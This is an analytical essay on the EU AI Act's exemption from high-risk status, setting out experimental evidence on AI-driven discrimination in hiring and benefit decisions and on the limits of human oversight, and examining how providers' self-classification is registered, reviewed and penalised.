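An overall accuracy figure may not show who bears the errors. Suppose a system advises on 1,000 benefit claims from people over 50 and 1,000 from younger people, and half of each group is entitled to the benefit. It makes 50 mistakes in each group, so it is 95 per cent accurate for both. But 40 of its mistakes about older people are recommendations to refuse entitled claimants, compared with 10 of its mistakes about younger people. The system therefore wrongly recommends refusal for 8 per cent of entitled older claimants and 2 per cent of entitled younger ones.

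To count mistakes, the provider needs to know the right answers. A panel of experts can supply them for old benefit claims by deciding the claims again, but there is often no right answer to who is the best candidate for a job. Researchers instead test for discrimination by giving a system the same CV under different names. *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) reports significant discrimination in simulated CV screening, especially against Black men. According to the University of Washington, where Wilson and Caliskan work, the three language models they tested favoured white-associated names 85 per cent of the time and female-associated names 11 per cent of the time, and never favoured a Black man's name over a white man's.

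A provider that tested race and gender separately would probably have expected Black women to do worst, and would have missed the problem for Black men. The amount of detail in the test CVs also affects the results. TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* reports that biased results rose by 22.2 per cent when the CVs contained only a name and a job title. Testing only long CVs would therefore understate the risk to school leavers. Newer models may behave differently, so a provider has to test the model it sells.

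Many companies do not know which groups people belong to. The Danish job portal Jobindex stopped asking jobseekers for their gender in 2021, to prevent recruiters from considering it. To measure gender bias there, Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, had to infer gender from first names, using data from about 600,000 people who had stated theirs. The method was very accurate when it assigned a gender, but it assigned none to 5.5 per cent of people, some of whom had first names that were not in the data. A name-matching tool is also most likely to fail people with rare names, so a provider should not simply drop them from a test.

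### How to measure influence on a decision

The most direct way to measure an output's material influence, meaning its effect on the substance of a decision, is to have reviewers decide the same cases with and without the output and compare their decisions.

Suppose a company sells benefits offices a tool that highlights the relevant passages in medical reports. The tool makes no recommendation, and the company considers it preparatory and therefore exempt. The company tests it on 1,000 past claims, 100 of which have handwritten reports. For each claim, one official decides with the highlights and another decides without them. The company assigns the officials at random.

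| Medical reports | Claims | Approved without highlights | Approved with highlights | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed | 900 | 540 (60%) | 549 (61%) | +1 point |
| Handwritten | 100 | 60 (60%) | 36 (36%) | −24 points |
| All | 1,000 | 600 (60%) | 585 (58.5%) | −1.5 points |

The tool reads handwriting badly and highlights too little, and the officials mistake missing highlights for missing evidence. The company would not see this in the average. Suppose the two officials disagree on 99 claims, with 57 approved only without the highlights and 42 only with them. The margin of error on the average change is then about 2 points either way, so the tool might have no effect on average. Among the handwritten reports, 26 claims are approved only without the highlights and 2 only with them. That is a drop of 24 points, give or take 9, which is very unlikely to be chance.

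Officials disagree even without the tool, so the company should have a third official decide every claim without the highlights. If the two officials without highlights disagree on 70 claims, the tool probably did not cause most of the 99 disagreements.

This experiment measures influence, not harm. If a panel of doctors finds that 24 of the 26 people were entitled to the benefit, the tool has harmed those 24. If the officials had been approving illegible reports out of kindness, the tool may have made their decisions more accurate. Influence can be beneficial. In two recruitment experiments, *Better Together* (2025) found that finalists chosen with information from AI interviews passed the final interview about 20 percentage points more often than finalists chosen from their CVs. The AI interviews strongly influenced who reached the final interview, and the employers seem to have benefited.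 The AI interviews would still count as having material influence under the Act, because that test does not depend on whether the influence is good.

### The Joint Research Centre's experiment

The European Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), ran one of the largest experiments on whether human oversight prevents discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report it in full in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025) and describe its design in a shorter conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

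The team first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany as "applicants". The applicants added up numbers against the clock, which stood in for work, and played a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. The researchers used the results to train models that predicted who would do well. The "generic" models used each applicant's gender, nationality, age, education, income and interview score. The "fair" models were fair only in a narrow sense, because they left out gender and nationality but still used age. EU law also prohibits age discrimination in employment.

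In the summer of 2023, a group of 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third worked without AI, a third with a fair model and a third with a generic one. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed. The researchers told the people using the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

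Gaudeul and colleagues found that, without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. The fair model removed the preference for women but not the bias over nationality. The generic model, which strongly favoured men, led them to discriminate against women and Italians. People were no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic one.

The professionals did not follow either model closely. Even when the model's overall grade for one applicant was two steps better than for the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most of them would have earned more by always following the advice. Yet this weak influence reversed the direction of the gender bias, because it pushed decisions the same way in case after case. A provider that measured only how often people followed its system might have concluded that the system had little effect on decisions.

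The setting was artificial, since adding up numbers is not much like a job and the professionals never met the applicants. Interviews with 13 of the professionals suggest that oversight failed partly because they saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, even where these conflicted with their own idea of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

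Earlier research had found that people tend either to follow automated advice blindly (automation bias) or to ignore it (algorithm aversion). Gaudeul and colleagues cite studies including Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's 2023 paper on public-sector decisions as evidence that people rely on AI selectively, depending on whether it supports what they already believe. Their own results partly fit this. The professionals overrode the fair model in favour of applicants they already preferred, but their preferences had no more effect with AI than without it.

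### Newer studies and where they conflict

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) found much stronger reliance. In the study, 528 people screened CVs for 16 jobs using simulated AI systems biased towards certain racial groups. The candidates were equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). Participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI or a neutral one. According to *BiasLab* (2026), participants with a biased AI picked the candidates it favoured up to 90 per cent of the time.

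The 90 per cent figure is a maximum, not an average. Because the candidates were equally qualified, participants had little reason to disagree with the AI, whereas the JRC's professionals could see differences in education and interview scores. This may explain much of the gap between the two studies. It also suggests that outputs influence decisions most when candidates are similarly qualified, so a provider that tests its system only on obviously strong and weak candidates will underestimate the system's influence.

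Wilson and colleagues found that even people who thought the AI's recommendations were poor or unimportant could be swayed by its bias in some circumstances. Asking reviewers whether they trust a system therefore cannot replace comparing their decisions. The researchers also tried a remedy, an implicit association test, which is meant to reveal unconscious associations. Participants who took it first could be 13 per cent more likely to select candidates who did not fit stereotypes about race and job status.

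Kaya and Bogers's field study is more encouraging. Jobindex's recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for suitable people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023, they have seen a list of 100 candidates recommended by AI before they search, which they can use or skip. Kaya, who works at Jobindex, and Bogers analysed 58,765 jobs over 27 months. They divided the share of available women whom recruiters contacted by the share of available men whom they contacted, so a ratio of 1 means parity and a lower ratio means women were under-represented.

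| Who chose the candidates | Ratio of women to men |
|---|---|
| AI alone (if Jobindex had contacted its top recommendations automatically) | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the recommendations | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who checked the recommendations, all contacts | 0.854 |
| The same recruiters, contacts from the AI's list | 0.791 |
| The same recruiters, contacts from their own later searches | 0.876 |

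Kaya and Bogers conclude that people and AI together produced the fairest lists, but the JRC found that human oversight did not prevent discrimination. The last two rows make these findings seem less contradictory. When recruiters picked from the AI's list, they improved on the AI but still did slightly worse than recruiters who ignored it. The gain came from recruiters searching for more candidates themselves. The JRC's professionals could not do this because they had to choose one of two people. Jobindex also hides names, photos and gender from its recruiters, while the JRC displayed gender and nationality.

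Differences between the two sets of jobs could also explain Jobindex's results, because recruiters chose when to use the recommendations, often based on the job's difficulty and industry. Even before recruiters got involved, the top recommendations had a slightly higher ratio for the jobs whose recruiters checked the list (0.710) than for all jobs (0.699). Only an experiment that assigned jobs at random could show how much of the improvement came from combining people and AI.

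The ratios also compare women and men in the whole database, regardless of qualifications, so a ratio below 1 does not prove discrimination. And the average hides differences between occupations. Women were over-represented among the people contacted in only 13 of 87 job categories. Men were over-represented even in some fields where most CVs belong to women, such as nursing and childcare.

### Does a human reviewer make an output harmless?

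These studies suggest that a biased output can still cause harm after a person reviews it. Reviewers passed the bias on in the JRC's experiment, often copied it in Wilson and colleagues' experiment, and reduced but did not remove it at Jobindex. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the JRC study, concludes that human oversight alone is insufficient and may perpetuate discrimination. The Commission's draft guidelines on the exemption reach a similar position through legal reasoning.

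Human review can still help. Jobindex's recruiters raised the ratio for the AI's list from about 0.7 to 0.79. *Better together*, a legal article, notes that the Court of Justice has linked human intervention to the fairness of automated decisions, in cases on airline passenger data and on the credit agency SCHUFA. The experiments suggest that this link depends on reviewers having information that the AI lacks, other options to choose from, and enough time to use both.

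Warnings are probably not enough. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to remain aware of automation bias. But the generic model influenced the JRC's participants even though they knew it might make them discriminate. *Human Oversight* (2025), by the data protection supervisor for the EU's institutions (EDPS), lists several mistaken assumptions about human operators, including that they know what to do, are able to do it and have the right intentions.

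A more accurate AI system can make its reviewers perform worse. Kaya and Bogers cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters did better with lower-quality AI, apparently because they stopped making an effort when the AI was good. A provider that reduces its system's error rate should measure again how well people catch the remaining errors.

### What Article 9 requires of high-risk systems

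Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage its risks throughout the system's life. The provider identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It estimates how serious they are when customers use the system as intended and when they misuse it in foreseeable ways, and it adds any risks that emerge after launch. It then takes measures against the risks and judges whether the residual risk is acceptable, for each hazard and overall. It must also test the system before launch against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance.

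Schuett analysed the 2021 proposal for Article 9 and found several key terms undefined. The final Act defines "risk" and limits Article 9 to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. It still does not specify how hard providers must look for risks, which metrics they should use or how much risk is acceptable.

Schuett suggests that a risk is known if the provider could discover it with reasonable effort, for instance in a public database of AI incidents. For risks that have not yet caused harm, the effort should grow with the potential impact, so a provider could almost never excuse itself by calling a catastrophe unforeseeable. On this reading, the risk that reviewers may adopt the biases of recruitment software is now known, because the experiments are publicly available.

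The measures follow an order taken from product safety. The provider first tries to remove a risk through design, then adds controls for what remains, and finally gives users information and training. If the highlighting tool were high-risk, its provider would first try to make it read handwriting properly. If that failed, the provider could block handwritten reports, and it would rely on a warning to officials only as a last resort. Schuett describes a loop in which the provider reassesses the risk after each measure and has to stop development if it cannot reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

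The meaning of "acceptable" is the hardest gap to fill. Schuett borrows a definition from an international guide on safety standards, under which what is acceptable depends on the current values of society, but adds that nobody has settled how fair is fair enough. Existing thresholds are conventions. Under a US rule of thumb, a selection ratio below 80 per cent is a warning sign of discrimination. Jobindex's recruiters would pass when they worked without AI, at 81.3 per cent, and fail when they chose from the AI's list, at 79.1 per cent, although the two figures are nearly the same. Kaya and Bogers use the rule only for illustration and warn that it may not suit the EU.

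### The European risk-management standard

A harmonised standard could fill some of these gaps. The one for Article 9, prEN 18228, is a draft. The drafting committee finished a version in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The draft went out for formal comment in May 2026. Germany's standards body, DIN, collected comments on its bilingual version from 11 September to 11 November, according to its *AI Risk Management* (2026).

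CEN and CENELEC, the two European standards bodies responsible, plan to publish the standard on 30 March 2027. That would leave providers about eight months before the rules for Annex III systems apply. To save time, the bodies have decided to skip the final vote if the response to the draft is positive. In that case, they will deal with the comments in the next version, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A serious objection raised this autumn might therefore not change the text that providers use in 2027.

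CEN-CENELEC's draft, *AI Risk Management* (2026), addresses some of Schuett's criticisms. Schuett wanted rules on how companies organise risk management, and the draft has a section on management's responsibilities. Schuett also wanted it to be clear that the purpose is not just to protect the provider, and the draft excludes risks faced by organisations from its scope. The draft also has sections on test plans, testing in real-world conditions and evaluating the overall residual risk.

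The draft standard "does not specify acceptable risk levels" and requires the provider to establish objective criteria for them. An annex discusses how to set criteria for interferences with fundamental rights, but it is informative, so a provider can follow the standard without adopting the annex's advice. The European Ombudsman, who received a complaint about how the standards bodies work, has pointed out that these bodies have to make discretionary choices as well as technical ones. The legislators left the acceptable level of risk to the standards bodies, which have mostly left it to the provider, whose own product will be judged against it.

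The standard has good reason not to set one limit for every system, because an error rate that is tolerable in exam marking would be far too high for a system that controls a water supply. But it could have required every provider to publish its criteria, or at least to set separate criteria for the groups most at risk. Without such a requirement, the provider of the highlighting tool could choose a limit of 2 points on the average change in approvals, which its tool would meet.

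### Intended task and measured effect

For high-risk systems, then, the Act requires tests but does not set the pass mark. For systems whose providers claim the Article 6(3) exemption, it does not expressly require tests at all. The Commission's draft guidelines decide those claims by the task the provider intends the system to perform, whereas the experiments measure what happens when people use it. The two can give different answers:

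| | Tests find little influence | Tests find strong influence |
|---|---|---|
| **The provider intends the output to help decide the case** | Ranking tool that recruiters ignore: high-risk | Ranking tool that recruiters follow: high-risk |
| **The provider intends only a preparatory or procedural task** | Tool that files applications by vacancy: exempt | Highlighting tool that misleads officials about handwritten reports: probably exempt |

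The test results make no difference to the classification in either row. That is reasonable for the ranking tool, since recruiters who ignore it this year may follow it next year. It is harder to defend for the highlighting tool, which leads officials to refuse people who would otherwise have received a benefit. The Act's wording leaves some room for a different answer. Recital 53 refers to a system that has no impact on the substance of a decision, and a court could treat impact as a question of fact, in which case an experiment would be strong evidence.

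### Should providers have to test before they claim the exemption?

The best argument for compulsory tests is that reasoning alone does not reveal these effects. Nobody would guess from the highlighting tool's description that it causes people with handwritten reports to lose benefits. An authority also cannot rely on vendors' claims. *Invisible Filters* (2025) cites a 2020 review of commercial hiring algorithms by Raghavan and colleagues, who found that vendors often claimed to reduce bias without offering empirical evidence. *BiasLab* also argues for evaluating language models before employers use them for advice. The models it tested consistently favoured the use of AI in hiring, so employers should not rely on them when deciding whether to adopt it.

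The experts and policymakers the JRC consulted also stressed assessing real outcomes rather than just compliance with rules. A test before launch would provide some information about those outcomes.

The most obvious objection is the time this takes. If an official needs 20 minutes for each claim, the experiment with 1,000 claims and three officials per claim takes 1,000 hours. A small company might reasonably decide to accept high-risk status instead, or not to launch the product. The provider could cut the time to 200 hours by testing 100 typed and 100 handwritten reports, and this would still reveal the problem, but it would have to suspect in advance that handwriting mattered.

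A trial may also be a poor guide to ordinary use. Officials who know they are being studied will probably read more carefully than usual. Jobindex tells its recruiters to spend less time on each job in busy periods, which Kaya and Bogers think may explain why their ratios vary from month to month. A provider that ran its trial with well-rested volunteers in a quiet week could get a result that no customer would see.

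Tests could weaken protection if a good result were enough for an exemption. The provider of the JRC's generic model could have argued that the model's influence was not material because people chose the better-graded applicant only 55 per cent of the time. Yet the model discriminated against women and Italians. Test results should therefore be possible grounds for removing an exemption, but never for exempting a system that fails the existing conditions.

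With that restriction, a duty to test seems worth the effort. A provider could measure error rates by group for any tool that handles information about individuals. This test needs human reviewers only to establish the right answers. The provider would compare decisions made with and without the output only if the people deciding a case see that output, as they do with highlights, summaries and translations. A tool that just marks duplicate applications would need only the error test. The provider would have to set the groups, the cases and the limit before the trial. It would also have to keep the raw decisions so that an authority could recalculate the result for a group the provider had not considered.

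## How consistent assessments are and who checks them

The provider decides whether Article 6(3) exempts a listed system, and nobody has to approve that decision before the system goes on sale. An authority can recalculate the provider's test results only if it knows the system exists and has reason to doubt its classification. It therefore matters whether different people would classify the same system the same way, and who reviews the decision afterwards.

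### How people classified their own systems

The fullest account of this is FRA's *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. Between summer 2024 and early 2025, its researchers held 38 interviews with people who develop, sell or use AI and with outside experts. The interviews concerned systems in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden, and covered five areas of Annex III:

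- asylum, including a tool that analyses applicants' speech to work out where they come from
- education, including a tool that assesses how well young children read
- employment, including tools that rank applicants or recommend vacancies to jobseekers
- law enforcement, including a tool that estimates whether a reported theft is false, and another that predicts violence and self-harm among prisoners
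- public benefits, including a tool that transcribes and summarises conversations between applicants and caseworkers

FRA's initial mapping suggested that all of these could be high-risk. Some interviewees agreed, some did not, and others could not decide. In some cases, interviewees discussing the same system classified it differently. The study shows that such disagreement exists, but FRA gives no figure for how common it is.

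The reasons people gave are more informative than their conclusions. Several of them have little to do with the legal test, at least as the European Commission now reads it in its draft guidelines:

| Reason for thinking a system is not high-risk | Why it does not settle the question |
|---|---|
| It does not process personal data | This rules out profiling, but the system must still meet one of the four conditions |
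| Protective measures have removed the risks | None of the four conditions concerns protective measures |
| A person can override the output | Human involvement does not change the system's intended purpose |
| It is a small part of a wider assessment | The parts count as one system if together they materially influence a decision about an individual |

The tool that assesses children's reading, for example, evaluates each child. This is very likely profiling, and if so, the tool cannot be exempt. Its provider, however, thought it performed a narrow procedural task because it was a small part of a larger system.

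People also made the opposite mistake of applying the high-risk label too broadly. One interviewee, whose organisation both provides and uses a tool that recommends jobs to jobseekers, considered every AI system in recruitment inherently high-risk. Under the draft guidelines, such a tool falls outside Annex III if only the jobseeker sees the results. Another interviewee, in public benefits, reasoned that classifying people's health for social insurance is high-risk with or without AI, because a wrong decision can do so much damage. This is a sensible view of the harm, but it does not follow the structure of the Act.

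The interviews took place before the Commission had published any guidance on high-risk classification, and many interviewees said they were waiting for it. They would probably classify systems better today, since the draft guidance at least makes clear that an override button is not enough. The draft is less helpful for the tool that transcribes and summarises conversations, which two people working on it considered high-risk because it would contribute to decisions. Transcribing looks procedural because it only changes the format of what an applicant said, but a summary may leave out a medical condition that the caseworker then never hears about.

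### The rights that nobody mentioned

None of the providers and deployers whom FRA interviewed assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They mostly looked at data protection, technical performance, and legal or business risks to themselves. Some also tested for bias. People knew more about discrimination than in a similar FRA study in 2020, but this did not necessarily lead to better assessments or better protective measures.

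They often missed the right most closely connected to their own field. Nobody in education mentioned the right to education, and nobody in employment mentioned the right to engage in work. Nobody in law enforcement mentioned the presumption of innocence or the right to a defence. So a developer of the tool that flags false theft reports could have checked its data security and its error rates by ethnic group without asking what happens to an honest person whom the police suspect of insurance fraud because of the tool.

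Their protective measures were just as uneven. People relied heavily on human oversight, and most of the other measures dealt with privacy or bias, even when people had identified other risks. FRA attributes this partly to a lack of examples. Many of the systems are new, and there is little evidence about which measures work.

FRA's study covered only 38 people and chose its cases for variety, so it cannot give a reliable percentage for the whole market. But no interviewee in three different fields mentioned the central right, which is probably not just chance in who was interviewed. If the Court of Justice decides that providers relying on the exemption must show that no significant risk remains, many will have to assess risks to rights they have not considered.

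### Counting the unclear cases

The best-known count of assessment outcomes is now mainly of historical interest. In 2023 appliedAI, a Munich-based initiative, used the draft Act to classify more than 100 AI systems in use at companies. FRA reports that 1 per cent of the systems would have been banned, 18 per cent were high-risk, 42 per cent were low-risk and 40 per cent were unclear. These figures add up to 101, presumably because of rounding. The share of high-risk systems could therefore have been anything from 18 to 58 per cent, depending on how many of the unclear cases were high-risk.

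appliedAI did this before the legislators added the Article 6(3) exemption, which gave assessors another question to argue about. The final Act and the draft guidelines have also settled some points that were open in 2023, so the 40 per cent says little about how many systems would be unclear now. Nor is it a measure of disagreement. Two assessors can each be quite certain about a system and still contradict each other.

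To measure disagreement, several people have to classify the same systems independently, and the result needs some care. Suppose two lawyers each review 100 listed systems, and each finds 80 high-risk and 20 exempt. They agree on 76 of them, which sounds respectable. But two people who handed out those labels at random, in the same proportions, would agree on about 68 (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

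κ = (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25

A kappa of 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance, so 0.25 is poor. The two lawyers both exempt only 8 systems, and each exempts 12 that the other would not, so they agree on only a quarter of the 32 systems that at least one of them would exempt. Reporting only the percentage agreement, here 76 per cent, hides this disagreement about exemptions, which matters to providers, whether the assessments come from lawyers, online checkers or language models.

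Assessors can agree with each other and still be wrong, for example if they all believe that an override button takes a system out of the high-risk class.

### Why providers lean towards a low rating

Honest confusion should produce errors in both directions, but companies have a financial incentive to classify their systems too low, because duties under the Act increase with the level of risk. A regulator may want a higher classification so that it can examine the system more closely. The "risk hacking" that Gasiola and colleagues warn about can include manipulating a system's measurable features as well as choosing a convenient method.

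Some changes a company might make in response are welcome. If the provider of an interview scheduler stops recruiters from seeing requests for a sign-language interpreter, the product becomes safer. The concern is with changes that improve only the assessment result, such as choosing a convenient formula or testing only on easy cases.

The Commission's reading of Article 6(3) reduces that danger, because a provider does not have to calculate a level of risk that it could manipulate. But the provider still has an incentive to slant its description of the task. It could say that the same software "organises applications", which sounds procedural, or "identifies promising applications", which does not.

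A provider can also avoid the question by deciding that its software is not AI. This is more attractive than claiming the exemption, because the provider then has nothing to document or register. One employment provider told FRA that its system was not AI under the Act because it did not use deep learning, although the same interviewee thought the system threatened fundamental rights. Another predicted that companies would say they "just have, you know, regression tools", which can be equally harmful. Several respondents to the Commission's public consultation on the definition of AI were also concerned about developers relabelling AI as traditional software.

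The Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition did not end this. They exclude some established methods for making optimisation more efficient, including linear and logistic regression, even though logistic regression is also a common machine-learning algorithm. FRA wants authorities to interpret the definition broadly so that it also covers simpler systems. I find it hard to see why a candidate's protection should depend on whether the software that rejected them uses a neural network or a regression.

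Organisations can also be too cautious. An expert told FRA that uncertainty can make organisations reluctant to use high-risk AI at all, and that classifications may vary with company culture. A cautious bank may well classify too many systems as high-risk. The bank bears the cost of that mistake, whereas wrongly exempting a system mostly harms other people.

### The case for letting providers judge themselves

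Under EU product law, manufacturers normally check many products themselves and declare that they comply, while outside bodies examine mainly the more dangerous ones. The AI Act is similar. Even for high-risk systems, most providers in the Annex III areas check their own compliance through a procedure called internal control. If an exemption from high-risk status needed official approval, a tool that finds duplicate applications would face more outside scrutiny before launch than a high-risk tool that ranks the applicants.

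Approval would also require many staff. If providers claimed 5,000 exemptions a year and each took an official two days to review, the reviews would take about 45 people working full-time, before any appeals or new versions. These officials would need to understand both AI and fundamental rights, and few people do. The European Parliament and Council said that one of the reasons they postponed the high-risk rules was that national authorities were being set up slowly.

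These are good arguments against reviewing everything in advance, but weaker ones for trusting self-assessments, because an AI system's mistakes are often not noticed and corrected as faults in ordinary products are. A driver notices when a brake fails, but a candidate whom a recruitment tool wrongly filters out gets the same rejection as everyone else, and neither the employer nor the provider may ever learn of the mistake. FRA accepts self-assessment but says that it works properly only alongside independent bodies with enough money, staff and expertise.

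### The written assessment

The first check is the provider's own file, which Article 6(4) requires before the system goes on the market or into service. The table takes the four items that the European Commission expects in it and applies them to a tool that files job applications by vacancy and marks duplicates:

| Content | An answer that reveals little | An answer an authority could check |
|---|---|---|
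| The intended purpose | "Streamlines recruitment" | Files each application under the vacancy the applicant named and marks exact duplicates. The contract and the advertising both exclude ranking |
| Why Annex III covers the system | "Used in human resources" | It processes job applications for employers, which falls under the recruitment entry |
| Which condition applies, and why | "Narrow procedural task" | Condition (a), because it compares vacancy numbers and file contents, and the recruiter decides whether to delete anything |
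| Why the system does not profile people | "No profiling takes place" | It uses names and vacancy numbers only to match files, and produces no score or prediction about anyone |

Both versions contain all four items, and the draft does not say how much detail is enough. The detailed answers are more useful because someone could show them to be false. For example, an inspector can open the product and see whether it produces a score.

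The provider must keep the document ready in case a market surveillance authority asks for it, but does not have to send it to anyone unprompted. An authority can request the document only if it already knows about the system, and the next check is meant to give it that knowledge.

### The attempt to abolish registration

A provider that claims the exemption must also register the system in an EU database. The Commission proposed removing this duty on 19 November 2025, in changes that Osborne Clarke (2026) marked up in a copy of the Act. A provider would still have had to write its assessment and produce it on request, but the system would no longer have appeared in the database.

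The proposal was part of a wider effort to cut compliance costs. It has some merit, because the Act treats these systems as not posing a significant risk, and a small company may resent having to list its harmless filing tool among sensitive uses. But without the register, authorities would have to rely on complaints, press reports and chance to know which assessments to request.

The European Parliament and Council kept the registration duty but reduced the information that providers claiming the exemption must submit. Recital 22 of the amending regulation calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" but says that the requirements should be simpler and more proportionate. The regulation therefore deletes points 7 and 9 from section B of Annex VIII, which lists the required information. Providers no longer have to submit a short summary of the reasons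 for the exemption (point 7) or a list of the member states where the system is available (point 9).

The remaining fields are mainly the provider's contact details, the system's name and status, its intended purpose and the condition the provider relies on. This saves providers little work, since they have to write down their reasons anyway and could have pasted in a paragraph. The loss seems larger to me. Two companies might both register a tool that "organises job applications" under condition (a), when one tool sorts by vacancy number and the other by how well the candidate fits. The summary of reasons might have revealed that the second tool assesses candidates. Without the list of countries, an Irish inspector can no longer tell from the register which of these tools are on sale in Ireland.

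The European Commission also encourages deployers to look up a system's exemption in the register before they buy the system. If a system is registered as performing a "narrow procedural task" but advertised as a "smart candidate finder", an employer has good reason to ask the seller about the discrepancy.

The register has a further gap in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control. Entries in these areas are not public, and as FRA notes, providers there do not have to register which condition they rely on. Even authorities with access can therefore see that a system is exempt but not why. People in these areas are also the least likely to notice an error themselves. An asylum seeker, for example, is unlikely to find out that software flagged their accent as doubtful.

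### Review under Article 80

A market surveillance authority that has sufficient reason to doubt an exemption must evaluate it against the conditions in Article 6(3) and the Commission's guidelines. This gives the guidelines practical force even though they are non-binding. Secure Privacy advises companies to document their reasons for any classification that contradicts the guidelines. According to *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026), from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, even the draft is likely to shape how authorities interpret Article 6 from 2027.

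An order to comply covers every copy of the system across the EU, not just those in the country that investigated. If the provider fails to act, the authority can restrict the system or take it off the market.

The authority will have difficulty reaching "sufficient reason" when a system is exempt. For a high-risk system, the Act produces regular warnings, because providers must report serious incidents, certain deployers must submit fundamental rights impact assessments, and people can ask for an explanation of some decisions that rely on the output. None of this applies to an exempt system, so the authority receives the fewest warnings about the systems that only the provider has assessed.

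Equality bodies and other authorities that enforce fundamental rights can also help check assessments, because Article 77 gives them access to documents that companies create under the Act. Since the European Parliament and Council rewrote the article, these bodies apply to the market surveillance authority, which must obtain the documents from the provider if necessary and without undue delay. An equality body that receives several complaints about the same recruitment tool could request the documents to see why the provider considered the tool exempt. It may have to wait longer than if it could ask the provider directly, but it keeps any powers it has under other laws.

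The Commission's AI Office does most of the checking when a company builds a system on its own general-purpose model. It can act on a complaint, inspect premises, demand explanations of how a system works and make a company's promises binding. If a national authority asks it to look into such a system, it has four months to say whether it will. Exceptions to its responsibility include critical infrastructure and systems that police or border authorities provide themselves.

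A lack of money and staff may limit supervision more than a lack of legal powers does. Data protection authorities are due to supervise high-risk systems in policing, migration and the courts, but FRA found in 2024 that some of these authorities were struggling to carry out their existing duties.

### Do the fines deter anyone?

A provider that misclassifies a system by mistake is not fined if it complies in time, so fines mainly threaten providers that misclassify on purpose. Article 99 caps fines for breaching a provider's main duties at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies the cap is the lower of the two, and the 2026 amendment extended this to "small mid-caps", the next size up.

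Suppose, for illustration, that meeting the high-risk requirements costs €200,000 and that authorities review 5 per cent of exempt systems. A provider that is unsure whether its system is exempt can pay €200,000 now, or claim the exemption and face a 5 per cent chance of paying it later, an expected cost of €10,000. It would choose to pay now only out of conscience or legal caution.

For a provider that cheats deliberately, the fine has to make up the difference. Cheating stops paying when the chance of review multiplied by the total cost of being caught reaches €200,000:

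0.05 × (€200,000 + fine) = €200,000

The fine would have to be €3.8 million to make honesty the cheaper choice, or €800,000 if authorities reviewed 20 per cent of systems. But the 3 per cent ceiling limits the fine for a small company with a turnover of €2 million to €60,000. With a fine of that size, authorities would have to review about 77 per cent of systems.

This leaves out some serious consequences for the provider and assumes that the authority can prove the provider's motive. An order to fix a product that hundreds of customers already use is disruptive, buyers may sue or leave, and a public finding of evasion would be very bad for a company that sells to governments. Proving motive will often be difficult, since a vague file could result from either dishonesty or confusion. The risk of review probably matters more than the size of the fine, particularly for small providers.

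Failing to document and register an exemption may be even cheaper, because Article 99(4) does not list these duties among those whose breach can be fined up to €15 million. The penalty therefore depends largely on national rules. The European Parliament and Council, however, allowed the AI Office to impose fines for breaches of any applicable provision, including those not on the list.

### What critics wanted from the guidelines

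Objections to this arrangement predate the Act. Besides Parliament's lawyers, FRA lists civil-society organisations and academics who criticised the exemption and its reliance on providers' judgement in 2023 and 2024. FRA itself advised the Commission to give the exemption a clear and narrow meaning, because technology that seems merely supportive can still strongly influence decisions. It gave the example of the speech analysis tool in asylum cases. A provider might call the analysis preparatory, but if the result is wrong and no official corrects it, an applicant may lose the right to asylum.

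The draft guidelines go a good way towards this, because a tool that gives a specific evaluation of an applicant's origin would not count as preparatory. They are sometimes unclear, for example in their conflicting paragraphs on AI agents, but the Commission has said the final version will reflect feedback from its consultation.

FRA also wants the Commission and national authorities to monitor how providers use the exemption, especially in policing and migration. It recommends that the Commission consider deleting any condition that providers interpret too broadly or in contradictory ways. Article 6(7) of the Act allows this only if there is "concrete and reliable evidence" that the deletion is necessary to maintain the level of protection.

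Complaints alone are unlikely to supply such evidence, since they come from the few people who realise that something has gone wrong. A random sample would be better. Article 80 lets authorities carry out checks using the information in the database, so they could request the files of 200 randomly chosen exempt systems and fully evaluate any that looked doubtful. If 30 turned out to be high-risk, the rate of wrong exemptions would be about 15 per cent, give or take 5 percentage points. If 24 of those 30 relied on the condition for preparatory tasks, the Commission would have a reason to delete that condition or rewrite its guidance on it. Two reviewers should classify each system separately, because otherwise nobody could tell how many of the 30 were the provider's errors rather than the reviewer's.
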